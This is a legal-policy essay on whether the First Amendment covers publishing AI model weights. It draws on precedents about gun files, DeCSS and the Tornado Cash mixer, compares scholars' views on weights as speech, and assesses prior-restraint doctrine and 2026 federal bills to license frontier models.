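On 6 February 2026, California's attorney general and the San Francisco City Attorney (2026) announced a civil suit against Gatalog, a group that publishes gun designs online. The California Attorney General's *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc* names two organisations and three men, one of whom had gone by "Ivan The Troll" online. It accuses them of unlawfully distributing code for printing guns and banned accessories, and of helping people make guns illegally.

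Bloomberg Law's *California AG Sues Florida Company Over 'Ghost Gun' Blueprints* (2026) reported that California used the files to build a working handgun, to show what they could do. The demonstration is good evidence that the danger is real, which the government must prove under *Junger* when it restricts code. It also fits the Third Circuit's approach because it focuses on what the files do.

California's harder problem is that one of the companies is in Florida and neither website has its servers in California. The defendants sued in Florida, and Defense Distributed reports that on 27 February a federal judge there found the Third Circuit's test persuasive and denied them temporary protection. In May, *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026), an article on the gun-industry site AmmoLand, reported that they had expanded that suit and that Gatalog's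 files were still free to anyone on Odysee, a site for sharing videos and other files. California residents could presumably still download them three months after the state sued.

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Most cryptocurrency payments are public, so anyone can follow coins from one address to another. A mixer hides the trail by pooling many people's coins and letting each person withdraw the same amount to a new address. Tornado Cash does this with smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, which is a shared ledger kept on thousands of computers. Its developers made the main contracts immutable, so nobody, including the developers, can alter or delete them.

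In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The sanctions barred Americans from any dealings with it, and the listing included its website and certain wallet addresses (Morgan Lewis, 2024). GitHub, where the developers kept their source code, took the code down almost immediately. In September the Treasury clarified that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code, and GitHub put it back. GitHub had removed more than the government required, probably because the penalty for removing too little was much worse than the penalty for removing too much.

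Six users of Tornado Cash sued and lost in the trial court, but they won in the Fifth Circuit on 26 November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The Treasury had acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President block property in which foreigners have an interest. According to Greenberg Traurig (2024), the court held that the immutable contracts are not property because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* (Levin, McDonald and colleagues) likewise describes the decision as one about the limits of the Treasury's powers. Congress could in principle extend those powers, since the court did not rest its decision on free speech.

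The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The contracts had kept running throughout because they had no operator who could obey an order to stop them.

### Publishing code or running a service?

In August 2023, prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They argued that Storm and his partners ran a business, paying for the website through which most customers reached the contracts and making money from its use. They did not charge the publication of source code as a crime by itself.

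Storm's lawyers replied that he had no control over the contracts and that the government was punishing him for writing software. The judge let the case go to trial. In August 2025 the jury convicted him of running an unlicensed business but could not agree on the money laundering or sanctions charges. Later that month a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without bad intent is not a crime.

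A Dutch court had been harsher on Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer. In May 2024 it sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering and rejected his defence that he had only built a neutral tool. He appealed. His conviction comes closest to holding a programmer responsible for what strangers do with software he can no longer change. However, he too had worked on the website and profited from the project.

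The case against Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin app with its own mixer, was simpler for prosecutors. Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill ran the server that coordinated the mixing and collected fees from it. They pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and that November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four. Authorities had seized the website and servers when they arrested the two men in April 2024, which stopped the service. The app's source code was already public, and other programmers later released their own version, called Ashigaru.

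Courts have also punished a mixer operator who did not publicly identify himself as its operator. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction, finding the forensic evidence that tied him to the service reliable enough.

Prosecutors pursuing a service can seize its servers, trace its fees and point to its operator's daily decisions, including those made after the operator learned that criminals were among the customers. A company that sold access to a banned AI model would be in much the same position as Samourai. Someone who posted the weights once and had no further involvement would be harder to prosecute, unless the law made the posting itself a crime, as New Jersey's does for gun files.

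### Winning the case and removing the file

In these disputes, court rulings barely affected whether people could still get the file. The studios beat Corley and the licensing association lost to Bunner, but DeCSS remained available either way. New Jersey successfully defended its law, but Gatalog's designs were free on Odysee a few months later. The Treasury lost in *Van Loon*, but the Tornado Cash contracts had already been running while the sanctions were in force.

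The restrictions did change who was willing to offer the file. Corley took DeCSS down, Defense Distributed began turning away customers, and GitHub removed code that it was allowed to keep. All three were easy to identify and had something to lose. This change may matter even if the file is still available elsewhere, because a file that people must search for will usually reach fewer of them than one on a well-known site. The courts did not measure that effect in any of their rulings, so these cases cannot show how much use the bans prevented.

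| File | Legal basis | Who was pursued | Did the restriction stand? | Did the file stay available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCSS (*Corley*) | Digital Millennium Copyright Act | A magazine publisher | Yes, in 2001 | Yes, on other sites |
| DeCSS (*Bunner*) | California trade-secret law | Bunner and other people who posted it | No, the order fell in 2004 | Yes |
| Liberator and other gun files | Federal export rules | Defense Distributed | No final ruling on free speech; settled in 2018 | Yes, on file-sharing sites |
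| Printable-gun files | New Jersey criminal law | Defense Distributed, by threat of suit | Yes so far; Supreme Court petition pending | Yes, though the company screens out unlicensed people in New Jersey |
| Gatalog's gun files | California civil law | Two organisations and three individuals | Suit filed in February 2026 | Yes, in May 2026 |
| Tornado Cash contracts | Federal sanctions | The software, its website and wallet addresses | No, in 2024 | Yes, nobody could delete them |
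| Tornado Cash and Samourai as services | US money-transmission, money-laundering and, for Tornado Cash, sanctions law | Founders and developers | One conviction at trial and two guilty pleas in 2025 | The code did; Samourai's own servers went offline |

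## Is publishing model weights speech?

How closely a court would examine a ban on distributing model weights depends on whether publishing them counts as speech. If it does, the government has to justify the ban under one of the First Amendment tests. If it doesn't, the ban is an ordinary regulation, and the government needs only a rational reason for it, which it can nearly always supply. Lawyers call this a question of coverage. As the Third Circuit explained in the New Jersey gun-file case, coverage means only that a court must consider the free-speech claim, which may still fail.

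No court appears to have decided by early December 2026 whether publishing model weights is speech. Two rulings that year involved AI companies' free-speech claims, but neither judge had to decide whether a model is speech. In the first case, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that makes developers disclose facts about their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported that the court found the law probably constitutional because it compelled only commercial speech. The case was on appeal in July, when the Open Markets Institute (2026) joined a brief supporting the state. Tech Brew's *Anthropic fought the US government and won* describes the second case, in which a judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's free-speech rights by blacklisting it in retaliation for criticizing the government.

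### Weights as part of a machine

Rozenshtein argues that publishing weights amounts to supplying a working part of a machine, because of how people make and use them. Software produces weights during training, so nobody writes them, and nobody can read them either. He compares the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't tell what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it by computer. People use weights by loading them into a machine that turns inputs into outputs.

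Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech merely because they convey information about the model. He uses an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which the best way to teach someone how a padlock works is to give them the padlock, but if that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech. Rozenshtein would therefore ask whether people use a file more to express ideas or to get something done. He admits that this is a spectrum with no clear dividing line, but thinks weights are well toward the functional end.

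*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article whose co-authors include Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, applies the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which requires that a person intend to convey a particular message and that the audience be likely to understand it. Burning a flag at a protest easily meets this test, but the article argues that posting a model's billions of numbers does not, because nobody put a message into them and nobody could get one out. It notes that leading experts needed months and a lot of computing power just to begin working out how a medium-sized model worked.

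*Securing the Weights*, a conference presentation by Trevino and Nikolich (2026), likewise concludes that distributing weights is conduct. It adds that security researchers treat weights as valuable operational assets that need protection from theft. This fits the functional view, since a thief presumably wants to run the model.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably covers a model's training and inference algorithms but probably not its weights. Engineers write the algorithms as text, discuss them with each other and learn them in graduate courses, whereas nobody discusses the weights number by number. The paper compares a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas to the people building it, although this doesn't make the lift shafts and fire exits speech.

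Mark and Scher want the government to approve powerful models before release, so the conclusion that weights fall outside the First Amendment suits them. But they also expect courts to presume that a ban on publishing AI research is unconstitutional. A state might therefore be able to stop a developer from posting a model but not from publishing a paper on how to build it.

The functional argument is weakest where it relies on people's inability to read weights. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code. The Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein's encryption case expressed no opinion on object code, though Mark and Scher say the panel refused to protect it. The Second Circuit reasoned in *Corley*, the DVD case, that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and it treated object code as speech, although Rozenshtein writes that courts have avoided doing so.

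Model weights could count as speech even though people can't read them, so the argument that publishing them isn't speech is stronger when it rests on the developer's purpose. A novelist who writes in ones and zeros is telling a story that a patient reader could recover. It is much harder to say what the developer of a general-purpose model is telling the people who download the weights.

### Weights as encoded speech

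The fullest argument on the other side is in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024). Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, objects to calling weights instructions. An AI system contains algorithms, which are the steps the computer follows, and data, which the algorithms work on, and weights are data. Courts have given governments considerable latitude to punish people for spreading instructions, such as how to make illegal drugs or evade tax, but he argues that these cases don't apply to a file that contains no instructions for anyone.

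Paradis argues that the data in a language model represent a vast body of human writing that the developer selected. In his view, the writing is speech and so is the selection, just as an anthology expresses its editor's judgement even if the editor wrote none of the poems. He sees no reason why encoding the result as numbers should remove the protection that the writing and its selection already had.

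He has a good answer to the objection that people can't read model weights. Nobody can read the pits on a CD or the raw contents of a digital photograph either, and both need software to decode them. Speech also doesn't have to state a definite idea. The First Amendment covers music, which has no literal meaning, and courts protect a song's tune as much as its words.

The comparison with a music file is flawed because a player reproduces the recorded song, while a language model normally generates new text instead of reproducing the books in its training data. Paradis concedes that models abstract their training data far more than ordinary compression does, but doubts that this matters under existing law.

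*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that human intent matters a great deal. It accepts that changing the format of a photograph or song doesn't affect its protection, and that object code is speech, but in each case a person meant to produce that particular picture, sound or program. It also acknowledges that models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data almost word for word, which gives Paradis some support. A developer might hesitate to rely on that in court, because authors suing it for copyright infringement could quote its argument that the weights are a compressed copy of other people's books.

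Paradis is right about the engineering. The computer executes the inference code and uses the weights as numbers in its calculations. But the distinction may not matter much to judges. Defense Distributed, a gun-file company, made a similar argument when it told the courts that its design files "do not self-execute" and were "mere information stores". The Third Circuit still faulted the complaint for not showing what the files expressed.

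The company also relied on a 2011 case about the sale of doctors' prescribing records, in which the Supreme Court remarked that creating and spreading information is speech. The Third Circuit held that the remark was not part of the decision and did not make all information speech. Rozenshtein responds similarly to the idea that weights are scientific data, like seismograph readings. He argues that even if the First Amendment covers such data, people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world.

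Paradis limits his argument to language models. He assumes that a protein-folding model would get only the protection that scientific data gets. His argument therefore doesn't cover specialised biology models, which some governments may be especially keen to restrict.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, concedes more than Paradis does. In comments to NTIA, it said that weights are not code, that people cannot understand them directly, and that they are something like a very complex database. But it argued that people do "read" weights by using inference software, which produces text or images. On that basis, weights are arguably more expressive than encryption code, which only scrambles messages.

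CDT also argued that the reasoning of the encryption cases applies wherever the government tries to stop people from expressing scientific knowledge. In a joint letter it led with Mozilla, it warned that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Researchers do use weights for scientific dialogue. If a paper reports that a new training method makes models more honest, readers can check the claim much better by testing the model than by looking at a chart.

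Kerr's padlock analogy is the natural reply, since the researcher is still explaining a thing by handing it over. But undisputed evidence of how cryptographers use source code helped Bernstein before the Ninth Circuit panel. AI researchers could try to gather similar evidence about weights, which would probably help them more than any analogy with music.

### The developer as editor and the user as reader

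Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, that the First Amendment protects what models produce, because developers have a right to edit and the public has a right to receive information. This approach doesn't depend on finding a message in the weights file, but it concerns outputs, so applying either right to weights takes a further step.

The right to edit comes from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The majority said that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expressive, even if algorithms carry out the choices. Barthold argues that developers make similar choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and decide what it should refuse.

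There is good evidence that these choices affect the views a model expresses. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, and the public blamed Google, which changed the system. Paradis notes that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer quite differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. The Chinese government audits training data for ideas it considers wrong.

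It is less clear that *Moody* helps anyone challenge a weight ban. The state laws in that case would have changed which views the platforms carried, while a ban on publishing models that can design cyberweapons would leave developers free to give their models any political opinions. That difference doesn't settle the question, because a law that stopped a newspaper from distributing any copies would be unacceptable even if it left the articles alone. But the newspaper example relies on the agreement that newspapers are speech, and there is no such agreement about weights.

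*Moody* also has weaknesses as a precedent. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts on another ground, so its discussion of editing was not strictly necessary to the result. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately and asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it leaves a language model to decide which posts are hateful. Barthold thinks that some human choice anywhere in the process is enough, and points out that Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where his paint would land.

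The right to receive information looks more promising. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the American who wanted to read the material. An American who wanted to download Kimi K3 could make a similar argument, even if its Beijing developer, Moonshot, had no First Amendment rights.

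Model hubs might prefer to rely on *Smith v. California* (1959), which Barthold also cites. Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for stocking an obscene book. The Court reasoned that if booksellers were liable for the contents of every book, they would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. A hub that was liable for every model it stored would probably store fewer models too.

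Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using the model, just as the government couldn't justify banning a video game on the grounds that it is made of object code. But he argues that most users don't need the weights, because they use closed models or access a model through the cloud.

This answer was stronger when he gave it in 2024. A company can't sell access to K3 without a copy of the weights, so a ban that kept the file from hosts would also cut off customers who never download anything. Some people also want to run a model privately or alter it, which a cloud service may not allow. But someone who can't use K3 can put the same question to a dozen other models. A court might therefore see a ban on one model as a small burden on readers, and a ban on all open models as a much larger one.

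This seems the strongest argument for coverage, since it works even if weights don't express anyone's message. But it protects access to the model, so it helps a user who would lose the model altogether and gives much less help to someone who wants to upload the file to one more website.

### What the chatbot cases add

The right to receive information matters here only if it covers a model's output. One court has considered whether it does, in a Florida mother's suit against Character Technologies. Her teenage son had been talking to one of the company's chatbots before he killed himself. According to Courthouse News, the company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit and cited similar suits over an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons.

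In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She wrote that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM is a large language model), and that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, guesses that the defence lawyers will take "at this stage" as an invitation to try again later. Conway did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*.

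Outside groups were divided. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had told the judge that output has no human intent behind it and should not count as speech. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) called her analysis cursory and asked for quick review by a higher court. The case later settled, leaving only one trial judge's provisional view, which did not resolve the readers' argument.

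Atkinson and colleagues argue that a model's output is not speech, because speech requires someone who intends to say something. They compare the output to scraps of black cloth on a factory floor, which are not speech, unlike a black armband worn at an anti-war protest. If the output is not speech, they argue, listeners have no constitutional right to receive it. They add that developers disclaim their models' output. Google, for example, tells users that Gemini's suggestions don't represent its views.

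If they are right, the right to receive information does not protect weights, and CDT's comparison with reading is much weaker. The editing argument is weakened less, because developers do intend many of their training choices. Atkinson and colleagues accept that the more closely a developer directs a model towards a particular output, the more likely some protection becomes. The models that governments worry about would then have the weakest claim to protection, since developers build the largest ones to answer almost any question. A small model trained to argue for vegetarianism, which nobody is proposing to ban, would have a much stronger claim.

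Even if model output is speech, it doesn't follow that weights are. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects text people produce with a language model, as the user's speech, but they don't extend that protection to the weights. A printing press isn't speech either, but a ban on presses would seriously burden people who write essays. For roughly this reason, the Lawfare article would give tools for expression some protection, though less than it gives speech itself.

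### One file, three people

Suppose three parties post the same language model. A company puts the weights on a model hub for its customers. A researcher posts them with a paper on how the model was made to stop inventing facts, so that others can check the result. Someone anonymously redistributes them by torrent without comment. The table shows how each would probably fare under the two main views and the Third Circuit's test, which depends on who is communicating through the code, with whom, and for what purpose.

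| Who posts the weights | Weights as machine instructions (Rozenshtein) | Weights as encoded speech (Paradis) | Third Circuit's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, for customers | Not speech, though customers may have a right to use the model | Speech, because the company selected the material | Doubtful, because customers mostly want to run the model |
| Researcher, with a paper | The paper and source code are speech, but the weights are not | Speech | The best chance of the three, with evidence that other researchers use the weights to examine the finding |
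| Anonymous re-distributor, with no message | Not speech | Probably speech, although the uploader selected nothing | Probably not covered |

Paradis's answer depends on the file, so it hardly changes from one person to the next. Rozenshtein reaches the opposite answer, which is nearly as constant. The Third Circuit's test separates the three people because it requires each of them to show that their own use of the weights communicates ideas.

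The company's audience makes it harder to argue that the weights are speech. The Third Circuit drew on *Corley*, which distinguished a programmer who communicates with other programmers from one who supplies a program to ordinary users. The First Amendment may not cover supplying a program to ordinary users at all. The company could strengthen its position with evidence of the editorial choices it made in training. But even if the court agreed that the weights were speech, governments can generally restrict commercial speakers more easily than others, as CDT notes.

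The researcher is addressing people who will study the model, which is close to what Bernstein wanted to do with his encryption code. A government lawyer would answer that the download page is open to everyone and that most visitors will just run the file. A dissenting judge in Bernstein's case accepted much the same argument about encryption software.

The re-distributor might cite *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the Supreme Court treated handing over a recording of someone else's phone call as speech, like handing out a pamphlet. If Paradis is right about weights, the comparison is fair, since people who distribute pamphlets don't have to write them. But the Third Circuit stressed that the recording was delivered to let the recipient know what the callers had said, whereas people usually share a torrent of weights to let strangers run the model.

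Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment applies when the release is itself a protest, for instance against AI regulation, but he thinks the ban would then need to pass only intermediate scrutiny. A stricter standard might let anyone defeat a weight ban by attaching a political slogan to the file.

A ban could therefore be valid against most people who post weights but fail against a particular researcher, who would be easy to find because their name and employer are known. The First Amendment would probably give the least protection to anonymous re-distributors, against whom a ban is hardest to enforce because they are much harder to find. They have the weakest claim and would have to go to court to make it.

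The Supreme Court could change this if it takes the gun-file case. Defense Distributed has asked it to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". If the Court says yes, courts nationwide would follow the Sixth Circuit's approach in *Junger* and consider a file's function only at a later stage. Even then, someone defending the publication of weights would have to show that weights are communicative computer code, and both CDT and Atkinson and colleagues say weights are not code.

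## Could a ban or a release licence survive a free-speech challenge?

A ban on distributing model weights could survive even if courts decided that publishing them is speech, because governments often restrict protected speech lawfully. Its chances would depend on what the government objects to in the file, and on whether the law blocks publication in advance or punishes it afterwards. A narrow criminal ban would have a fair chance, but a licence that officials can refuse at their discretion would probably fail.

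### Function or ideas

A law is content-based if it treats speech differently because of its subject or message. Such laws normally face strict scrutiny. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which governments pass much more often.

*United States v. O'Brien* (1968) is the leading case on laws that restrict expression as a side effect. The Supreme Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card in protest against the Vietnam War. The government needed the cards to run conscription, a purpose unrelated to his protest. Under the Court's test, such a law is valid if it lies within the government's powers, serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restricts no more expression than that interest requires.

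A weight ban fits this test well if the government objects only to what the model can do. Salib, Bloomfield and their co-authors make this argument in Lawfare about a hypothetical bill limiting the transmission of weights. They think the bill would survive a challenge and note that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. Paradis, who treats weights as encoded speech, would apply strict scrutiny, though he admits in Lawfare that his view is contestable.

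Exemptions can turn a neutral law into a content-based one. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in drug marketing but still let researchers and others get them. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck the law down because it singled out one kind of message and one kind of speaker. A weight ban that let universities but not companies publish a model would be open to the same objection.

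A language model's function is often hard to separate from the ideas it expresses. If a model breaks into a computer network by itself, the government can fairly say that it is regulating a tool. But if the worry is that the model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the harm comes through words that a person reads and acts on. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) suggests how a court might handle this. A federal statute barred some Americans from teaching groups on the government's terrorist list how to use international law peacefully. The Supreme Court held that the ban depended on what the teachers said, so the *O'Brien* test was too lenient. It still upheld the ban, largely because it deferred to the government's judgement about terrorism. A ban on models that are good at explaining biological weapons could therefore face a stricter test and pass it.

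### What the 2025 cases add

In 2024 Congress made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute or maintain TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025). It assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny because the government's aim, to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, did not depend on the content of the videos they watched. The justices gave weight to officials' predictions about what China might do, and they did not fault Congress for leaving out other apps that collect a lot of data.

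This is the closest precedent for a ban that binds model hubs instead of developers, but the Court called its ruling narrow. The law also let ByteDance keep the app available by selling it, whereas a change of owner would not make a set of weights acceptable. Most importantly, the government could not easily reuse its argument about data. Someone who runs Kimi K3 on their own computer need not send any data to Beijing, so the government would have to rely on what the model can do or on flaws hidden inside it.

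In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Six justices applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that Texas may keep this material from children and that the burden on adults, who have a right to see it, was incidental. The other three wanted strict scrutiny because the law regulated speech based on its content.

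*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages, better supports a rule that makes model hubs check who is downloading a dangerous model than a ban on publishing its weights. The government could defend a ban by analogy, arguing that nobody has a right to receive help with a bioweapon and that the ban burdens the model's lawful users only incidentally. But the Texas law still lets adults visit the websites after proving their age, whereas a ban would keep the weights from everyone.

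Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. On free speech, at least, the two 2025 decisions gave it more room, because both let the government win without proving that it had chosen the least restrictive rule.

### Stopping publication beforehand

The government has a much harder time when it tries to prevent publication. In June 1971 the *New York Times* began printing a secret Pentagon history of the Vietnam War, and the government got a court order halting the series. Fifteen days later the Supreme Court ended the restraint by six votes to three. The Court's short opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct,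 immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

The harm from releasing weights would easily count as irreparable under Stewart's standard, since nobody can recall them once they are out. Immediacy is harder to prove. A release usually does harm only if someone later chooses to misuse the model and succeeds, and the government would struggle to show that this is sure to happen.

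Justice Byron White agreed with Stewart but added that prosecutors might be able to charge the newspapers after publication. He also doubted that an order would achieve much, because many unauthorised people already had the documents.

In March 1979, Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, stopped the monthly magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Warren thought that the article might help a country build the weapon faster, and that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. He could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allows such orders. The government had no comparable statute in the Pentagon Papers case. That September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its suit the next day. The magazine then published the article,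 and no appeals court ruled on Warren's order.

*The Progressive* is the best precedent for blocking the release of a dangerous model, because it concerned technical information that could contribute to a catastrophe. But it is only a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, which makes it weak. The case ended after the information appeared elsewhere, and an attempt to restrain a leaked model would probably end the same way.

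A permit system raises a further problem, which the Supreme Court addressed in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who conceded that they would have approved it. The Court reversed his conviction because of how the censorship worked. It required three safeguards:

- The censor must decide within a short, fixed period.
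- A censor who wants to refuse must go to court and prove that the law allows the film to be banned.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The Ninth Circuit panel ruled against the encryption rules that Bernstein challenged because they lacked these safeguards. But the Supreme Court later held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a content-neutral permit system doesn't need all of them. Chicago required permits for large events in its parks, and the Court found it enough that the city had clear grounds for refusing them and that applicants could challenge a refusal in court. If a judge saw a weight licence as a neutral rule about dangerous machinery, the government might need fewer safeguards than *Freedman* requires.

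It would be unwise to count on a ban or a release licence surviving a free-speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems right. Protections such as a deadline and a court hearing would take the government some time and legal work, but leaving them out would risk the whole law on a question that no court has answered.

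### Punishing publication afterwards

A criminal ban avoids the special rules on prior restraint, but the First Amendment still limits what legislatures can punish. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker means to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Someone who uploads a model to a hub is very unlikely to meet that test.

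Courts have given less protection to people who supply criminals with practical help. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that *Brandenburg* did not protect the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, from a lawsuit by the families of three murder victims. The killer had followed the manual's instructions, and the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to assist criminals.

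Congress took a similar approach to bomb-making instructions in 1999. The statute makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to distribute information on how to make or use a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction. But the prosecutor must prove that the accused either intended someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence or gave it to a particular person knowing that this person planned such a crime.

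A weight ban with the same intent element would probably survive a challenge, but it would apply to almost nobody. Moonshot released K3 for people to use in research and products. Someone who posts a compressed copy probably wants to help people with small computers run it. Someone sharing a torrent does not know who the downloaders are or what they plan to do.

A legislature could instead prohibit the distribution itself because of what the file does, as New Jersey did with gun files. The legislature would still be wise to require that the accused knew what the file was. In *Smith v. California*, the Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction because the law punished sellers who didn't know what was in their stock.

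A ban also has to define the forbidden model narrowly. In July 2026 xAI asked a court to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" software, which makes fake nude pictures of real people. Mike Masnick of Techdirt detests these apps, but he called the law "ridiculously overbroad and pretty clearly unconstitutional".

### The review that already exists

The Trump administration already runs a review that works somewhat like a licence. According to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner (2026), the review is based on Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for examining frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 widely in the summer of 2026 but began with a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal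 think tank, saw this as turning government approval into a formal practice.

Warner and four other Democratic senators complained in August that the standards for judging a model's risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also objected to a directive the Commerce Department had sent to Anthropic in June, and warned that unpredictable treatment of American models would push customers towards Chinese open-weight ones. By mid-October the government had still not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

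The US government's AI risk review apparently doesn't cover open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, criticised this gap, which would leave out both the Chinese models popular with American start-ups and open models from companies such as Meta.

If the government extended the review to open weights, a court might still strike it down even if the government called it voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and told them it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as an unlawful prior restraint. A developer would have to show similar pressure and be willing to sue an administration whose goodwill it needs. OpenAI had little reason to sue over a short delay.

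### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious federal bills on frontier AI in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senate negotiators had been working on a similar power and a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

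The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), is the clearest example of a licence because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If weights are speech, applying this rule to them is a prior restraint, and the bill's survival would depend mostly on its deadlines, its grounds for refusal and its route to court.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They had announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Secretary would get emergency power to halt models almost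 immediately, while most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. That gap looks like the draft's weakest point on free speech, because if the safety standards take effect with the rest of the bill, a developer who received an emergency order in the first year would have few standards to judge it by.

The third bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. Its July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), expressly covers open-weight release. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available to others for copying or modification, and releasing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification that calls for a new risk assessment. The duties fall on a "frontier developer", an entity that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Training on that scale costs roughly tens of millions of dollars,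 so hardly any individual would qualify. The duties don't apply to someone who only re-uploads the file, because they haven't trained a model.

People who modify a model are a harder case. Under the July text, the computing power used for both the original training and any later fine-tuning counts toward the limit. A hobbyist who briefly fine-tunes a huge open model therefore has a frontier model, but probably isn't a frontier developer, because they did not use that much computing power themselves. A court might have to settle whether they count as one.

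The bill's basic duty is to publish a report, which raises fewer free-speech problems than a licence because developers need no one's permission to do it. They would have to publish the report, on a model's capabilities and risks, by the time they deploy the model, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Only the largest companies would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier for continuous assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts their number at roughly five. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reports that, under the June draft, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model if a verifier found it too dangerous to release.

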